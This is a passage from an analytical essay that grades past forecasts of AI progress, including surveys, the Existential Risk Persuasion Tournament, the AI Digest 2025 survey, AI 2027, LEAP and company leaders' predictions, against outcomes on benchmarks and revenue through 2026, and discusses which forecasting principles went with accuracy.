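By one count, 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and the researchers' answers implied about nine. The Brier score is a more precise measure:

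Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if an event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The researchers' median answers scored 0.21, but they would have scored 0.26 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long.

That is still a modest result. Someone who knew only that 31% of the milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The grading also requires judgment. Alexander credited AI with writing high school essays, but the count of ten excludes that milestone because nobody had shown that a fully AI-written essay earned high marks.

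The survey also looks less accurate now than it did in 2023. Its median date for AI that could think up and prove theorems worthy of a leading journal was 2066. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. People posed those problems, so AI hasn't fully met the milestone, but it produced the proofs about 40 years before the survey's median date.

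### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some participants were experts in these subjects and the others were superforecasters, a term that originally meant the most accurate 2% of participants in an earlier geopolitical forecasting tournament (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

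Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But a table in the same write-up has answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts with teammates and writing down their reasons. They could win money for accuracy and for reasons that helped others forecast better. Nobody would know the answers to questions about dates after 2030 for decades, so for those questions the institute instead paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say.

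By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
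| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1:

(21.4 × 25 × 43.5 × 8.6) ÷ (9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1 × 2.3) ≈ 65

But better language models drove all four at once. Treating them as one event, by taking the geometric mean of the four ratios, lowers this to about 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to the lower figure.

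The experts may also have done better on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general. On climate technology, where progress was slower than expected, they did worse than the superforecasters. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

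Individual participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple methods. The institute's summary doesn't include the comparison for AI questions alone, where assuming no change would have done badly.

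### Why didn't the two groups agree?

The tournament was mainly meant to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

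Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, which required them to argue in written comment threads with teammates they barely knew. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, and 9% of the superforecasters had.

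A better format might not have settled the disagreement about AI risk, because the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-range questions. Neither side could therefore expect events in the next few years to prove the other wrong. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

Forecasters were also paid for predicting other people's answers, but skill at this hasn't proved to be a good substitute for accuracy on AI either. Superforecasters predicted others' answers better than experts did, and in both groups the people who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar suggests that their estimates may deserve more weight if this skill is correlated with accuracy. But on the AI questions that have resolved, the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts.

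More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The tournament can therefore provide much stronger evidence about which group forecast better if AGI comes early.

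### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About 73% of participants said they had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The table compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

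| Quantity | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
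| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer than assuming no change on all five benchmarks. It was only slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was 7 points too high and assuming no change would have been 9 points too low.

The participants had sensible reasons to expect a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. AI companies worked hard on this benchmark, its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, and scores often rise quickly once they pass 50%. Epoch AI couldn't explain why the score stopped near 81% when models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. *AI 2027* made a bigger error on the same benchmark, predicting 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Forecasts can therefore overestimate AI progress, even in coding and in a year of rapid progress.

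Some participants who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought companies wouldn't publish high scores, because those would suggest their models were dangerous.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even from that figure, the doubling or tripling that many participants expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion, and it actually grew 4.8-fold.

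Participants also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in computer security, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. Their Brier score on these was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

The survey is little help in choosing between early and late AGI dates. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

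### How close was *AI 2027*?

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario by pace, where 1 means a quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For instance, the scenario had the leading AI company's valuation rising from about $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about three times as long.

Their February 2026 figure of roughly 65% hides large differences:

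- Revenue was slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, and the scenario had $18 billion.
- Time horizons matched a typical run of their model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 (a pace of 1.04). Compared with the faulty graph they had published, the pace was only 0.66.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, but probably no company had done a much larger training run since GPT-4.5 in February 2025.
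- The speedup of AI research was well behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was to begin with.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category equally gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. To their credit, they preferred the lower, less flattering figure, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative.

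By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise was real. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company an annual revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But they had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was the SWE-bench Verified forecast, among their worst misses, so the new pace figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier one.

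The scenario was less accurate about politics and competition. It described China combining its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but there is no sign of that. It also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead at the end of 2025 was at most two months.

Kokotajlo's earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", written in 2021, had the same strengths and weaknesses. It is among the longest-range AI forecasts that anyone can check in detail. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical claims were right and its political and cultural ones were mostly wrong. Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and later work as agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close.

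That is an impressive record for a five-year forecast. But people remember the essay because it came true. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody has graded all their predictions, so some of the essay's success could be luck. His later work is a fairer test, because people were already paying attention to him when he published it.

### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

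The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, LEAP, asks its panel for forecasts every month and will run until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP's long-range questions are still open, but AI has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with 18 months of events:

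| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
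| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest's participants, most of them early in their careers, forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. More than six months after that forecast, most of a panel of leading experts and superforecasters expected a score below 32% for the end of 2026, a level that had already been passed by the end of 2025.

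Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind around 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

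LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about the same prizes in August and September 2025, counting substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. If they thought each year equally likely, they gave only about 4% to the first year, when the apparent solution came. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

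According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

The groups differ less than his ranking suggests. In LEAP's first three rounds, superforecasters and experts mostly gave similar answers. Among the experts, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers were nearly indistinguishable. These four groups differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce.

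Todd also grades his own forecasts, and says that some of the early ones weren't formal. Of his panel forecasts, three fell within his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He was too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

### Were company leaders right?

Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts were slightly too early. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

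AI Forecast Ledger is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and found only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
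- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The two verdicts are partly compatible. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, whereas Todd considers the forecaster slightly early. The Ledger also collects the loudest claims, which are more likely to be exaggerated. Five cases is also a very small sample.

Todd's "only a little" could still mean a lot for AGI. Developments predicted within six months that take up to 18 take up to three times as long as forecast. If Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI within two to three years were off by up to the same factor, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Long forecasts may not slip as short ones do, but a record of being slightly early on six-month predictions doesn't make a three-year prediction reliable.

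The deadlines for AI company leaders' boldest predictions haven't passed yet. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI before January 2029. These predictions will test their forecasting much better than the ones settled so far.

### Did following the principles go with accuracy?

Combining forecasts has the best support. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved on individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Combining people's forecasts therefore mattered more than picking the right kind of person. But LEAP's forecasts were mostly too slow even after the institute combined them, because most panelists made the same mistake.

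Extending a trend also worked well, but forecasters had to choose which trend to extend. Todd says he was too slow because he set many of his forecasts halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress kept to the faster one. Nardo credits the best AI forecasters with taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. However, Cotra extended the recent trend in January 2026 and was still much too slow, and the SWE-bench Verified forecasts show that a score can also fall behind.

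General forecasting skill helped less with AI than its reputation would suggest. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some very important areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. It is unclear from the report whether AI is one of those areas. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and expect modest change, which works well for elections and wars. On AI, this habit made them slower than the experts to expect progress.

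The audit ratings don't match the forecasts' accuracy. Surveys of AI researchers received "followed" for both independence and judgment, yet the December 2024 survey appears to have been off by nearly three decades on mathematics. Todd found company leaders closer than most, though their dates received "broken" for judgment and disclosure. *AI 2027* has also been one of the more accurate forecasts, despite "broken" ratings for simplicity and its use of past cases.

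This is weak evidence against the principles, for three reasons. The ratings mostly concern how people arrived at dates for AGI, while the results concern benchmarks and revenue. The resolved questions cover only a few years, in which AI mostly beat expectations, so anyone who leaned toward fast progress looks good whatever their method. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would probably have ranked first and company leaders last, without either group changing its methods. Company leaders could also see unreleased models, which helps much more in predicting the next six months than the next ten years.

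Benchmarks also favor forecasters who follow AI closely, because they know which tests companies are working on and can predict scores well without knowing what the scores mean for real work. RE-Bench's tasks, for instance, give quicker feedback than most real projects, so an AI score of 1.13, where 1 is the level set by human experts, doesn't mean AI can replace those experts. Revenue is harder to dismiss because customers pay for work they find useful, and forecasters badly underestimated it in 2025.

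The results moderately support combining forecasts and extending recent trends, but show no clear benefit from the other principles. A better test would have the same people forecast the same questions with and without a given procedure, over a period when AI progress sometimes fell short of expectations. LEAP could run such a test before it ends in 2028 by asking a random half of its panel to write down reasons their forecasts might be wrong before submitting them.
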